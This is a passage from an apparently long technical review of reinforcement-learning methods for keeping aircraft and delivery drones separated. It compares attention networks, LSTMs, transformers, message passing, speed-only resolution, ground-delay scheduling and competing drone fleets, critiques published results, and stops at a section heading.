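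Groot and colleagues ran their own comparison in a setting where choosing the important neighbours should be harder. They put 20 aircraft into a randomly shaped area of about 10,000 square kilometres, which is denser than normal traffic. Each aircraft headed for its own destination with no fixed route. Every five seconds it could turn by up to 25 degrees and change speed, and the simulator applied the change instantly. The separation minimum was 5 nautical miles. The reward fell by one point for each step in which an aircraft had lost separation, and by a smaller amount when it pointed away from its destination.

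They tested three kinds of attention. The equations above describe scaled dot-product attention, and they class Brittain and colleagues' 2020 network as this kind. Additive attention adds the query and the key instead of multiplying them, then passes the result through a function that keeps it between −1 and 1. Context-aware attention, their own proposal, works like additive attention but calculates each value from the ownship's data as well as the intruder's. They also trained an LSTM with three different orders.

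| Method | Best average reward | Fewest losses of separation per episode | Smallest deviation from the direct course | Seconds per training episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive attention | −2.23 | 0.61 | 5.6° | 13.8 |
| Context-aware attention | −2.40 | 0.62 | 6.0° | 15.2 |
| LSTM, nearest aircraft last | −2.41 | 0.65 | 6.3° | 62.7 |
| Scaled dot-product attention | −2.95 | 1.10 | 6.7° | 11.7 |
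| LSTM, random order | −8.16 | 2.47 | 20.9° | 62.7 |
| LSTM, nearest aircraft first | −8.56 | 2.40 | 22.6° | 62.7 |

Aircraft that flew straight to their destinations lost separation about 20 times per episode, so even the worst methods learned a lot. The LSTM's results depended heavily on the order in which it received the aircraft. With the nearest aircraft first, its reward was slightly lower than with a random order, and aircraft lost separation nearly four times as often as with the nearest last.

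This may help explain the earlier disagreement. An LSTM with well-ordered inputs beat scaled dot-product attention, as Deniz and colleagues had found, but one with badly ordered inputs did much worse than attention. Whether attention or an LSTM performs better can therefore depend on which version of each a study uses.

Groot and colleagues recommend additive attention, but its lead over the best LSTM is small. It earned the higher reward in 56.6% of the last 1,000 training episodes, in a comparison based on one training run of each. They repeated training with different random seeds only for the three kinds of attention. In those runs, additive attention stayed ahead of scaled dot-product attention almost throughout, while context-aware attention varied widely. The figures in the table also come from different points in training. Additive attention had its fewest losses of separation around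 episode 2,150 and its straightest flights around episode 4,270, so no single network achieved both. Later in training, the aircraft lost separation more often because the reward allowed them to accept this in exchange for more direct flights.

Adding might work better than multiplying because, as Groot and colleagues point out, the dot product of two aircraft's velocities is zero when they fly at right angles, even if they are about to collide. The learned tables can correct for this by transforming the data first, but perhaps additive attention makes the task easier.

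Under their formula for additive attention, if scores must lie between −1 and 1, no intruder can have more than about 7.4 times the weight of another. With 19 intruders, one can receive at most 29% of the total weight. None could receive the 84% in the example above, so the best-performing method may have worked by combining information from many aircraft rather than by singling out one. It could still make a dangerous intruder stand out by giving it a large value.

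Attention has a clearer advantage in computing time. Training episodes took at least four times as long with the LSTM, because it processes the aircraft in sequence while attention can process them in parallel. The difference nearly disappears after training, when an episode takes 0.64 seconds with the LSTM and about 0.5 with attention. Groot and colleagues warn that the work in attention grows with the square of the number of aircraft, which could eventually favour the LSTM. The work does grow this way when a layer compares every aircraft with every other, but an ownship that scores only its own intruders needs just one score per intruder.

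*Using Relative State Transformer Models for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2023) found that attention over 20 aircraft did slightly worse than a selection of neighbours chosen by hand. The benefit of attention was that nobody had to decide which neighbours to include.

### Exchanging learned messages

In the methods described so far, each aircraft independently processes the positions and speeds that the others broadcast. In another group of methods, the aircraft exchange messages and learn during training what to send. Researchers describe the traffic as a graph, with a point for each aircraft and a line between any two that can communicate.

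*Multi-Agent MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2021), which is not about aircraft, sets out the general procedure. Each agent turns its observation into a list of numbers, then uses that list and each neighbour's relative position to calculate a message for that neighbour. It adds up the messages it receives and uses the total to update its list. These steps can repeat, and they need only local calculation and communication. Because each agent adds up its messages, the number of neighbours can vary, as it can with attention.

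Repeating the exchange lets information travel further. If A can communicate with F, and F with C, then after two rounds A's list includes information from C. A could then learn that, by slowing down, it is about to squeeze F against C. But A may still not speed up again, because with a local reward it gains almost nothing by helping.

Dalmau and Allard (2020), in *Air Traffic Control Using Message Passing Neural Networks and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, brought this approach to air traffic, with aircraft as agents that must cross a sector without conflicts. Isufaj, Omeri and Piera (2021), in *Multi-UAV Conflict Resolution with Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning*, applied a related method, which combines the neighbours' messages with attention, to small drones. In their graph, a line joins two drones only when the simulator predicts that they will come within 240 metres of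 each other. Each drone flies at a constant speed and, every two seconds, turns 15 degrees left, turns 15 degrees right or does nothing.

Isufaj and colleagues trained the system for 10,000 episodes with three drones, then for another 10,000 with four. The drones stayed separated throughout 5,650 of the episodes with three drones and 4,461 of those with four. These totals include the early episodes, before the drones had learned much. Training settled down after about 2,000 episodes with three drones and 4,000 with four. Even if every successful episode came after that point, the drones would have lost separation in at least a quarter of the later episodes. The drones never came within 4 metres of each other, the distance that the researchers count as a near mid-air collision.

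The drones learned to coordinate by usually turning left, as they did in most cases in the last 200 episodes of training. Two drones that meet head-on move apart if both turn left. This convention is effective, but drones can follow it without exchanging messages. Isufaj and colleagues conclude that communication allowed the drones to solve the conflicts, but they did not train any drones without it for comparison.

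The convention also has no equivalent in speed control, where the two aircraft have to make different choices. This experiment did not test whether messages help them do so.

Drawing lines only between drones already in conflict would also cause a problem in a queue. In the four-aircraft example, F and C are not in conflict until F slows down, so they would not be exchanging messages when F chooses to slow down.

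In *An Autonomous Free Airspace En-route Controller using Deep Reinforcement Learning Techniques*, Mollinga and van Hoof (2020) object to observing only the N closest aircraft, and to using LSTMs, which need the neighbours to be put in some order. They tested two versions of a controller that guides aircraft through three-dimensional airspace without fixed routes. One version weights each neighbour by attention, and the other takes a plain average. The attention version solved 89.8% of conflicts and had no crashes, while the averaging version solved 85.6% and had five. Learned weights therefore seem to help, at least modestly, but both versions used a graph, so the comparison doesn't show whether the graph itself was useful. Performance also fell as traffic became denser.

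### Position and intention

A message can be useful for coordination if it contains something the receiver could not have worked out alone. In Isufaj and colleagues' study, each drone starts with its latitude, longitude, heading and speed. The drones' first messages re-encode those numbers, which an ordinary position broadcast could supply, and don't include the turn each drone is about to make.

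An aircraft can predict where its neighbour will be from the neighbour's current position and speed if nothing changes. Because routes are fixed, it also knows where the neighbour will turn and which crossings it will pass. The only unknown is the speed the neighbour will choose next, which the aircraft needs to know. If A and B are both 40 miles from a crossing and flying at 450 knots, A doesn't know whether B will slow down, even with a perfect report of B's position.

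If B runs the same network as A, A could partly get around this by feeding B's observation into its own copy and calculating what B is likely to do. That works well when the network strongly favours one action. In a tie, though, the network may give equal odds to slowing down and speeding up, so A could not predict which B would choose.

Unless B announces its choice, A has to wait until that choice shows up in B's speed. Each failed attempt to choose differently uses up distance, which is why the aircraft had only six attempts in the earlier example. If they announced their intended speeds before acting, and drew again whenever the speeds matched, the attempts would use almost no distance. With ten rounds of messages in one 12-second interval, they would fail to choose different speeds in about one encounter in a thousand, compared with one in 64 for the six attempts in flight. Each aircraft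 would then have to fly the speed it had announced.

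## Dense traffic, unfamiliar routes and the limits of speed alone

Two aircraft can agree on which goes first and still lose separation if they agree too late. Suppose two airliners flying at 450 knots would reach a right-angled crossing at the same moment, and one can slow by 6% while the other speeds up by 3%. By the crossing formula, they have to start changing speed about 77 nautical miles, or ten minutes, before the crossing to pass 5 nautical miles apart. If one slows and the other holds its speed, the slowing has to start 114 nautical miles before the crossing.

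Aircraft spend about ten minutes in a short sector, so speed changes this small would often have to begin in the previous sector.

The angle of the crossing matters as well. If θ is the angle between the two directions of travel, the closest approach becomes

D × |vA − vB| × sin θ / √(vA² + vB² − 2vAvB cos θ)

With the same 6% and 3% changes, this gives the following distances for 5 miles of separation.

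| Angle between directions of travel | Distance from the crossing | Time at 450 knots |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 57 miles | 8 minutes |
| 90° | 77 miles | 10 minutes |
| 120° | 109 miles | 15 minutes |
| 150° | 211 miles | 28 minutes |
| 180° (head-on) | No distance is enough | – |

If two aircraft fly towards each other along the same line, changing speed only moves the point where they meet. Ribeiro's (2023) Delft University of Technology thesis, *Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning*, calls head-on and nearly head-on conflicts practically impossible to resolve without turning. One-way routes that never meet at very wide angles would avoid most of these cases, but the airspace designer decides the routes.

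### Speed changes too small to notice

A European project, ERASMUS (2009), tested how many conflicts airliners could avoid with changes of this size. It used no learning. A central computer on the ground predicted traffic about 20 minutes ahead and looked for speed changes between −6% and +3% that would remove conflicts. It then sent each aircraft concerned a time to reach a point on its route. Once the pilot accepted, the flight computer adjusted the speed. The changes were meant to be too small for controllers to notice.

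The project's rule of thumb is that a 5% speed change over 15 minutes adds 7 miles between two aircraft. This distance is measured along the route and assumes a speed of 560 knots. At a right-angled crossing, a 7-mile gap shrinks to about 5 miles at the closest approach, so the rule agrees with the crossing formula.

In a simulation with 4,031 conflicts, a planner that made small changes to aircraft speeds left 570 unsolved when it recalculated every three minutes and 882 when it recalculated every five. Small speed changes can therefore remove around 80% of conflicts if every aircraft takes part, but they removed only 40% when half the aircraft were equipped. In 2008, only 14% of aircraft had even the basic equipment.

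Pilots were less willing to accept larger speed changes. In a cockpit simulation, they rejected 9 of the 22 instructions to change speed by more than 3%, in some cases because they thought the new speed was outside the aircraft's safe range. If neither airliner in the example could change its speed by more than 3%, they would have to start 118 miles from the crossing instead of 77.

A controller might also step in to fix a conflict that the computer had already solved. ERASMUS found that controllers stop worrying about a pair of aircraft only when the two will pass roughly 15 miles apart, three times the legal minimum. The two airliners would need 232 miles, or 31 minutes, of flight to achieve that.

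The planner also needs good predictions. Granger, Allignol and Durand (2011), in *The Influence of Uncertainties on Traffic Control using Speed Adjustments*, tested a similar planner on 8,870 flights that crossed French upper airspace on one busy day in July 2010. Without intervention, the flights produced 2,305 conflicts. The planner worked 20 minutes ahead and could change speeds by up to 5% either way. In every row below except the first, it also had to allow for a 10% error in rates of climb and descent.

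| Possible error in predicted ground speed | Conflicts left, recalculating every 3 minutes | Conflicts left, recalculating every 5 minutes | Aircraft told to change speed (3-minute case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 9% | 24% |
| 2% | 7% | 11% | 41% |
| 5% | 15% | 22% | 59% |
| 10% | 38% | 50% | 79% |

An airliner at 450 knots covers 150 nautical miles in 20 minutes, so a 5% error in its predicted speed could put it 7.5 nautical miles ahead of or behind its predicted position. The largest permitted speed change, also 5%, could move it just as far. The planner has to keep other aircraft clear of the whole stretch where the airliner might be, so many of the conflicts it resolves would never have happened. Allowing a wider range of speeds matters less than predicting positions accurately. With perfect predictions, allowing speed changes of 15% instead of 5% reduced the share of unsolved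 conflicts only from 6% to 3%.

Prediction errors mattered less in ERASMUS, which still solved 82% of conflicts when it allowed 6 miles for the two aircraft's combined error. But ERASMUS added a fixed margin, while the uncertainty in the French simulations grew with time, which seems closer to how errors in speed and wind build up.

Aircraft that choose a new speed every few seconds can correct such errors as they fly, but an aircraft that waits for better information may have too little distance left for a small speed change to work.

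### Training on crossings at random angles

Aircraft that can hover have a much wider range of speeds. In 2026, Aziz and Wei used a circular sector with a radius of 30 miles. If two air taxis enter it at 110 knots and are due to reach the centre together, slowing one to 87 knots on entry will make them pass 5 miles apart. With that much control available, the harder question is whether a trained network can work on routes that were not in its training. The 2020 attention network needed further training in its transfer test, whereas Aziz and Wei wanted a network that needed none.

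They began by removing anything tied to a particular map from the observations. The ownship observes its own airspeed and how far this is from its desired speed. For each intruder, it observes:

- the distance left before a loss of separation, and before a near mid-air collision (500 feet)
- the intruder's direction relative to the ownship's nose
- how fast the intruder is moving towards or away from the ownship, and how fast it is moving sideways
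- whether the two have already lost separation

If someone rotated the whole sector, these numbers would stay the same, so the network doesn't have to learn northbound and eastbound traffic separately.

Relative directions also offer a way to break ties. When two aircraft cross, only one has the other on its right, so a shared network could learn that this aircraft gives way. Aziz and Wei don't report whether their network learned such a rule. The rule would fail if three aircraft met at equal angles, because each would have another on its right.

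The new observations also omit the intruder's route, so the ownship can't anticipate when the intruder will turn. They include the size of the difference between the ownship's current and desired speeds, but not which is higher. If the ownship is flying at 90 knots and the difference is 10, its desired speed could be 80 or 100 knots.

The network is a transformer that represents each aircraft as a list of 128 numbers, called a token. The ownship's token combines its speed data with numbers learned in training. An attention layer updates this token with information from the intruders' tokens, and the network uses the updated token alone to choose whether the ownship should slow down, keep its current speed or speed up.

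Aziz and Wei trained versions with one, two and three of these layers. With a single layer, the ownship's token draws on each intruder's token before the intruders' tokens have exchanged any information. The network needs a second layer to pass on how two intruders are placed relative to each other, for example that one is catching up with the other. The single-layer network did better overall, although a second layer should in principle help with the problem of the third aircraft.

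For training, the simulator drew two routes across the circle at a random angle between 0° and 180°, then added as many as 20 aircraft with desired speeds between 60 and 120 knots. Each network trained on about 75 days of simulated traffic, and the researchers repeated the training three times from different random starting points.

The researchers then fixed the weights and tested the networks on three layouts not used in training. In the first, three routes merged at one point. The second added a four-way intersection after the merge. The third represented unstructured airspace, with up to ten aircraft on randomly drawn routes that each had one turn. They averaged the results over 1,000 episodes and compared them with those of a network that used attention alone, like the 2020 system.

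| Layout | Near mid-air collisions per episode: attention alone | Near mid-air collisions per episode: one-layer transformer | Seconds within 5 miles per episode: attention alone | Seconds within 5 miles per episode: one-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training layout | 0.081 | 0.005 | 2,191 | 1,016 |
| Merge | 0.005 | 0.001 | 225 | 30 |
| Merge, then intersection | 0.010 | 0.000 | 556 | 97 |
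| Unstructured | 0.012 | 0.003 | 1,486 | 1,569 |
| Average | 0.027 | 0.002 | 1,115 | 678 |

The transformer also kept aircraft within 10 knots of their desired speed 70% of the time, compared with 57% for attention alone. It was safer on average without slowing the traffic more.

### What the averages hide

The headline figures of 0.027 near mid-air collisions for the older network and 0.002 for the transformer include the training layout, which accounts for three quarters of the older network's total. On the three unfamiliar layouts, the averages are 0.009 and 0.001. The transformer still has a clear lead on these, but it had less room to improve on the older network than it did with the training layout included.

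With the transformer, aircraft also spent an average of 678 seconds per episode, or more than 11 minutes, too close together. This total counts each pair separately, so two pairs that are both too close for a minute add two minutes. Aziz and Wei's aircraft very rarely came within 500 feet of each other, but they often breached the 5-mile minimum that the system was supposed to maintain.

Most of that time came from crowded episodes. When the training layout had no more than five aircraft in the sector at once, the total was 119 seconds per episode. With 11 or more, it was 4,060 seconds, over an hour. At the same density, the totals for the two merging layouts were only 79 and 215 seconds.

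The network did worse on the layout it had trained on than on two it had never seen, probably because the training layout was harder. Its routes could meet at any angle, including nearly head-on, where speed changes achieve little, and its aircraft had different preferred speeds. In the two merging layouts, all the aircraft had a preferred speed of 110 knots. The results show that the network can handle new merges without retraining, but those merges were probably easier than much of what it had trained on.

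In the unstructured layout, aircraft controlled by the transformer spent 83 seconds longer within 5 miles of each other than those controlled by the older network. The standard deviation between episodes was over 2,000 seconds, so the two results are best treated as equal. Aziz and Wei blame the restriction to speed changes, and the similar scores fit that explanation. If neither network can turn an aircraft, a better way of processing the traffic may not help much.

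The figures may understate the problem in unstructured airspace. Some of the randomly drawn traffic might have been impossible to separate unless every aircraft hovered, so the simulator ended a flight early if the aircraft had lost separation and was able to stop. After that, the flight added nothing more to the total.

It is hard to tell which change made the transformer better. Aziz and Wei suggest that it benefited from running 16 sets of attention weights in parallel and from having the ownship's data in its own token. They did not test these changes separately, and they don't make clear whether the older network received the new observations.

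### Adding climbs and descents

Aircraft that can change altitude can resolve conflicts that changing speed alone cannot. In 2024, Brittain and colleagues added altitude changes in a simulation of air taxis over New York City. The aircraft flew between 29 landing sites along existing helicopter routes, in five lanes stacked from 400 to 1,600 feet. The researchers generated 20 days of traffic by assuming that air taxis would replace 5% of the city's taxi market.

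Every four seconds, each aircraft's software picked one of six actions: slow down, hold speed, speed up, descend, hold altitude or climb. The penalty for starting to climb or descend was ten times the penalty for changing speed, which encouraged the software to try speed first. Each aircraft also observed every intruder's last action and next five waypoints, which showed where the intruder was going but not what speed it would choose next.

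They trained the network with soft actor-critic. PPO, which the earlier systems used, needs fresh experience from the current policy for each update. Soft actor-critic can also learn from stored experience gathered under older policies, so the simulators can keep running while the network trains. In the same number of training rounds, the new system learned from 2.36 billion recorded steps, compared with 256 million for the older one.

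In one of the study's two baselines, aircraft simply followed their flight plans. The other was the 2020 attention system, to which the researchers had added the same vertical moves. They measured safety with the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the software divided by the probability without it. A near mid-air collision meant two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

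Across 100 three-hour periods of traffic, the new system had a lower risk ratio than the older one at every fleet size. It did better even when its position reports contained random errors and the older system's were perfect. These errors were typically about 11 metres in latitude and longitude and 100 feet in altitude. The new system's lead grew when some aircraft received no information about the others throughout their flight.

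The researchers also varied how many aircraft in a fleet of 100 carried the software. When at least 95% did, the new system's risk ratio was 0.05, meaning near mid-air collisions were a twentieth as likely as with no software. When 75% or fewer carried it, the older system did better. The new network may have come to rely more on other aircraft cooperating.

The number of near mid-air collisions can rise even when the risk ratio stays constant. If doubling the traffic quadruples the number expected without the software, a constant ratio of 0.05 means the number with the software also quadruples. Brittain and colleagues report that the ratio levelled off at a fleet size of 250, but limited parking at the landing sites allowed only about 200 aircraft to operate at once. The levelling off may therefore reflect the parking limit rather than an ability to handle unlimited traffic.

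Both learning systems could climb and descend, so the study doesn't measure how much vertical moves helped. Such moves may not help. When Badea and colleagues added a second altitude level for their ten simulated aircraft, which could already turn and change speed, average losses of separation rose from 0.52 to 0.88 per episode. The network hardly learned to use the second level, possibly because ten aircraft produced too few situations that required it.

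### Why solving one pair at a time fails in a crowd

Simple geometric rules work very well for two aircraft. Both use the same formula to calculate their manoeuvres, and if it is well chosen, the manoeuvres are compatible without the aircraft exchanging messages. Ribeiro explains that these rules break down in dense traffic because of knock-on effects, like the one the follower caused when it slowed behind A. Each reaction also makes the traffic less predictable, so the next aircraft bases its manoeuvre on a worse forecast.

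A simple model shows how quickly these knock-on effects can grow. Suppose that resolving a conflict creates *k* new conflicts on average. Each original conflict then leads to a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

conflicts, as long as *k* is less than 1. If *k* is 0.2, the total is 1.25. At 0.8 it is 5, and if *k* reaches 1 the chain has no natural end. More neighbours mean a higher *k*, because there is less empty space to move into. If doubling the traffic raised *k* from 0.4 to 0.8 and also quadrupled the number of original conflicts, the total would be twelve times as high.

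Badea and colleagues recorded a similar jump when they tested their network without altitude changes on 20 aircraft instead of the 10 it had trained with. Losses of separation rose from 0.52 to 7.22 per episode, almost 14 times as many, while the number of possible pairs rose only about fourfold, from 45 to 190. Knock-on effects may have contributed, but the network had also not been trained on traffic this dense, and each aircraft observed only its two nearest neighbours, which may have contributed too.

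Training in heavier traffic seems to help a lot. A network trained with 20 aircraft averaged 1.48 losses of separation. It could also change altitude, but it mainly used turns and speed changes, so most of the improvement probably came from training at the right density.

Ribeiro concludes that reinforcement learning could not yet outperform the best geometric methods at resolving conflicts directly, because those methods calculate precise manoeuvres that deviate very little from the planned path. Learning was more useful for shaping the traffic before conflicts arose. In simulated city airspace, a learned system that set speed limits reduced losses of separation while aircraft moved between altitude layers. Another chose which directions of travel to allow in each layer, which led to fewer conflicts and faster flights than a fixed arrangement.

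### Holding aircraft on the ground

A crossing can handle only a limited number of aircraft an hour, however well they cooperate. Suppose two streams of airliners cross at right angles at 450 knots, taking turns, and must stay at least 5 miles apart. Each aircraft has to reach the crossing at least 57 seconds after the one before, which allows about 64 an hour. With the 3-mile minimum used in the 2019 experiment, the limit would be about 106. The experiment's near-perfect scores came from traffic well below that limit. Aircraft entered every four to six minutes, so no crossing would have handled more than about 30 an hour, even if each route had its own stream.

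Speed control can change when an aircraft arrives but cannot raise this limit. Flying 6% slower for a stretch that normally takes ten minutes delays an airliner by only 38 seconds, less than one 57-second slot. If aircraft keep arriving faster than the crossing can take them, those at the back eventually cannot slow down enough, and some have to take off later.

In principle, delaying flights before take-off could be enough to keep aircraft apart. In *Conflict-Free Flight Scheduling Using Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing for Urban Air Mobility*, Hemmati, Ayalew and colleagues (2025) assumed that every aircraft flies in a straight line at a constant speed, which let them calculate which departure times would bring any two aircraft too close together. Their program takes the flights in order and gives each one the earliest departure time that doesn't conflict with the flights before it.

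They tested this in a miniature simulation, 20 metres across, in which every route crossed every other and trips lasted 15 to 30 seconds. The average delay rose from 17.4 seconds with four aircraft to 33.1 with seven, when aircraft on average waited longer than they flew. These averages cover every possible order of departure, so a good choice of order would reduce the delay. The schedule would also no longer be conflict-free if an aircraft left late or met an unexpected wind.

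Chen, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing*, combined ground delays with learned speed control rather than relying on either alone. They worried that a network might give bad advice in traffic denser than it had trained on, so they limited the traffic reaching it with a method called demand-capacity balancing.

The method divides time at each crossing or merge into 200-second windows and limits the number of aircraft in each window, for instance to three. Before a flight departs, the method estimates when it will reach each of these points. If a window is already full, the flight waits on the ground until it fits into a later one. When all the flights are known in advance, an optimiser can find the departure times with the lowest total delay. For flights requested at short notice, a simpler version checks each request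 as it arrives.

This spreads the traffic out only roughly. Three aircraft could arrive within seconds of each other at the end of one window, and three more at the start of the next. So once airborne, the aircraft adjust their speeds using a learned policy that they all share, as in the earlier systems.

Chen and colleagues report that the learned policy performed much better when combined with demand balancing. The combination met safety targets that could not otherwise be met, and was more efficient than the alternatives they tested. Speed control also helped demand balancing, because it allowed more aircraft to pass safely through the busy points than ground delays alone.

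The two methods also interfered with each other, because the schedule becomes less reliable as aircraft adjust their speeds more. For example, a flight that slows to avoid a neighbour may reach the next crossing 38 seconds late and fall into a window that is already full.

The safety targets depend on an assumption about what happens after the software fails. Collisions were too rare to count, so Chen and colleagues estimated them from near mid-air collisions, which they defined as two aircraft coming within 150 metres. They assumed that about 1 in 200 of these would be a collision if nobody intervened, and that an onboard collision-avoidance system would cut that risk by a factor of 200. This gives an estimate of one collision for every 40,000 near mid-air collisions. If the onboard system worked only half as well as they assumed, the estimate would double.

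### Traffic with no safe set of speeds

Even a perfect planner cannot separate all traffic by speed alone. *Maximizing the number of solved aircraft conflicts through velocity regulation* (Cafieri, 2014) therefore looks for speeds that separate as many pairs of aircraft as possible, rather than requiring that every pair be separated. Any remaining pairs need a turn or a change of altitude.

In her example, five aircraft fly towards the centre of a circle at 400 knots, so all ten pairs are in conflict. The solver takes 0.16 seconds to find speed changes, between −6% and +3%, that separate them all. But this works only if the aircraft start far enough away. Five aircraft share the 9% range, so if their speeds are evenly spaced, each differs from the next by only about 2%. At right-angled crossings, a difference that small takes more than 300 miles to produce 5 miles of separation, while two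 aircraft using the full range need 77 miles.

A later formulation, *Maximizing the number of conflict-free aircraft using mixed-integer nonlinear programming*, also searches for the largest group of aircraft that speed changes can keep free of conflicts. The result could be more useful to a controller, who would know which aircraft needed a different instruction.

The learned policies have no such check, so they choose a speed even when no speed is safe. A loss of separation counts the same whether or not anyone could have prevented it. Running a solver like Cafieri's on Aziz and Wei's unstructured traffic would show how much of the 1,569 seconds a better policy could have avoided.

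## Cooperation between fleets that do not share a policy

Several delivery companies may one day fly drones through the same low-altitude airspace, each with its own aircraft and software. In most of the learning systems described so far, every aircraft carries a copy of the same network and so follows the same conventions about who goes first. Competing companies are unlikely to share their networks, so their aircraft would regularly meet others that had learned different conventions.

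### Conventions that don't match

If one company's software has learned to send eastbound traffic first and another's to send northbound traffic first, their aircraft will either both speed up or both slow down when they meet at a crossing. If each company is equally likely to settle on either convention at each crossing, two companies that train separately will agree at a single crossing half the time, and at all of three crossings one time in eight. Neither company would find the problem in its own tests, because its aircraft meet only each other there.

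*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) shows this failure in a simple traffic game. Ten agents crossed a grid to reach their goals, each observing only its surroundings. Repeated training runs produced two conventions, which differed in the side of the road the agents drove on. Agents scored well with their training partners and worse with agents from a run that had settled on the other side.

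Their remedy was to give the newcomer a few recorded actions from the group it was about to join. The newcomer still learns by trial and error in a simulator, but the training program maximises

expected reward + λ Σ log π(*a* | *s*)

where the sum runs over the recorded examples, π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded action *a* in situation *s*, and λ sets how much the examples count. The examples were too few to copy a good policy from, and agents that only imitated them did poorly. But they were enough to tip training towards the right convention. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020), a follow-up, describes this as enlarging the "basin of attraction", the set of starting points from which training arrives at the existing convention.

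Drones broadcast their positions and speeds, so a new operator could collect examples at a crossing by listening. But the method assumes that the group already has a stable convention. Two operators that start at the same time, or that keep retraining, have no fixed behavior to copy from each other.

### Two delivery fleets over Frisco

In their 2026 study of delivery drones, Sharifi and colleagues put two competing fleets into one simulated airspace over Frisco, Texas. Each company flew ten drones, five on each of its two routes, and all four routes were about 10.3 kilometres long. Each of company A's routes merged with one of company B's, and the two merged streams then crossed. New drones entered each route at random, apparently 35 to 85 seconds apart. The drones chose a speed change every three seconds. If two came within 100 metres of each other, the simulator counted a near mid-air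 collision and removed both.

Each company's ten drones shared one network and pooled their experience, but the two companies shared neither weights nor training data. Both networks used attention and were trained with PPO, and both fleets had the same reward function. Sharifi and colleagues trained each combination for 2,500 episodes with each of five random seeds, then ran 300 test episodes.

The simulated drones had either strong or weak equipment. The strong drones, based on a Google Wing model, could fly at up to 44.9 metres per second, speed up or slow down at 1.71 metres per second squared, and detect others within 1,000 metres. The weak ones, based on Amazon's MK30, could fly at up to 30.1 metres per second, speed up or slow down at 1.02 metres per second squared, and detect others within 750 metres. From top speed, the strong drone needs about 590 metres to brake to a hover and the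 weak one about 445. Each can therefore stop within its detection range, so weak equipment alone doesn't make a near mid-air collision unavoidable.

For comparison, some fleets followed hand-written rules that stayed fixed during training. The rules accounted for traffic on merging and crossing routes, distances to the next waypoint, and the nearest drone behind.

| Equipment | Fleet A | Fleet B | Near mid-air collisions per episode | Drones that finished, out of 20 | Flight time in minutes, A and B |
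|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strong, B weak | Random | Random | 7.99 | 3.96 | Not given |
| A strong, B weak | Rules | Rules | 0.77 | 18.53 | 5.88, 7.13 |
| A strong, B weak | Learned | Learned | 0.22 | 19.55 | 7.23, 8.94 |
| A strong, B weak | Learned | Rules | 0.006 | 19.98 | 6.58, 7.60 |
| Both strong | Rules | Rules | 0.53 | 19.42 | 5.05, 5.05 |
| Both strong | Learned | Learned | 0.30 | 19.79 | 7.42, 7.54 |
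| Both strong | Learned | Rules | 0.14 | 19.90 | 5.46, 5.02 |

With unequal equipment, two learned fleets had 71% fewer near mid-air collisions than two rule-based fleets. The rule-based fleets are a serious baseline, but the learned fleets still had 0.22 near mid-air collisions per episode, or about one for every 90 deliveries.

Sharifi and colleagues conclude that the two policies reached an equilibrium, since both fleets' rewards levelled off after about 1,200 episodes. But one fleet might still have been able to do better if it alone changed its policy. Testing this would require freezing one fleet's network and training the other against it from scratch.

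The two fleets trained together for 2,500 episodes, so each had time to adapt to the other. The researchers also built in a rule about which drone gives way. A drone observes only the intruders that will reach the next merge or crossing before it does. The drone that will arrive first therefore does not observe the later one, and only the later one can yield. With that restriction, two fleets can hardly learn opposite conventions about whether eastbound or northbound drones yield.

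The five training runs would allow a harder test with no further training. Fleet A from one run could fly with fleet B from another, which gives 20 pairings of policies that were not trained together. Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game suggests that some of those pairings could do noticeably worse.

### Near mid-air collisions within and between fleets

Most of the remaining near mid-air collisions with the learned fleets involved one drone from each company. The published figures add up as follows for drones of the same fleet and drones of different fleets.

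| Equipment | Policies | Within a fleet | Between fleets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong, B weak | Both rules | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| A strong, B weak | Both learned | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Both strong | Both rules | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Both strong | Both learned | 0.04 | 0.26 |

Learning cut near mid-air collisions within fleets by 90% with unequal equipment and 83% with equal equipment. It cut those between fleets by only 40% with unequal equipment and 13% with equal equipment. This is consistent with drones cooperating best with others that run the same network.

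Merging may just be hard, but the layout of the routes is another possible explanation. Each merge joins a route from company A with a route from company B, so two drones arriving at a merge from different routes always belong to different companies. At the crossing, only about half of all possible pairs are from different companies.

The paper's text and table disagree about where the near mid-air collisions happened in the unequal fleets. According to the text, most of the remaining ones occur at the merges, and those at the crossing disappear over time. The table puts all 0.22 at the crossing and none at either merge. The text better fits the table's column for equal equipment, which has 0.30 at the merges and none at the crossing. The text also suggests that many drones never reach the crossing because they fail at the merges. That was true of the random fleets, but more than 19 of the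 20 drones in the learned fleets finished their flights.

The equal-equipment figures are also inconsistent with each other. Each near mid-air collision removes two drones, so at 0.30 per episode about 19.4 drones should finish, but the table lists 19.79. The unequal-equipment figures are roughly consistent. With equal equipment, the three combinations rank in the same order on both measures, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers.

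Sharifi and colleagues tested seven combinations, but none in which all 20 drones shared one network. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much safety the fleets lost by keeping their policies private.

### Why a rule-based partner was easier

The safest combination paired a learned fleet with a rule-based one. With unequal equipment, it had 0.006 near mid-air collisions per episode, or about two in 300 episodes. Sharifi and colleagues take this as a sign that the learned policy adapts well to others.

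A simpler reason may be that the rules stay the same throughout training, so a fleet that trains beside them faces an ordinary learning problem with a steady target. A fleet that trains beside another learner must adapt to a partner whose behaviour keeps changing, which also makes independent learning unstable. If this is the reason, freezing one learned fleet and training the other for longer should bring a similar improvement.

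The drones in the weak, rule-based fleet also almost stopped getting too close to each other, which a steady target can't fully explain. When the weak fleet flew with another rule-based fleet, pairs of its own drones had 0.26 near mid-air collisions per episode. With a learned partner, they had 0.001. The weak fleet used the same rules in both cases, so the traffic around it must have changed. The learned drones probably left more room, which gave the weak drones fewer reasons to brake in front of followers from their own fleet.

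A rule-based partner was about 37 times safer than a learned one when the fleets had unequal equipment, but only about twice as safe when their equipment was equal. Slower drones may be easier for a fast, far-sighted fleet to fit around.

### Safer but slower

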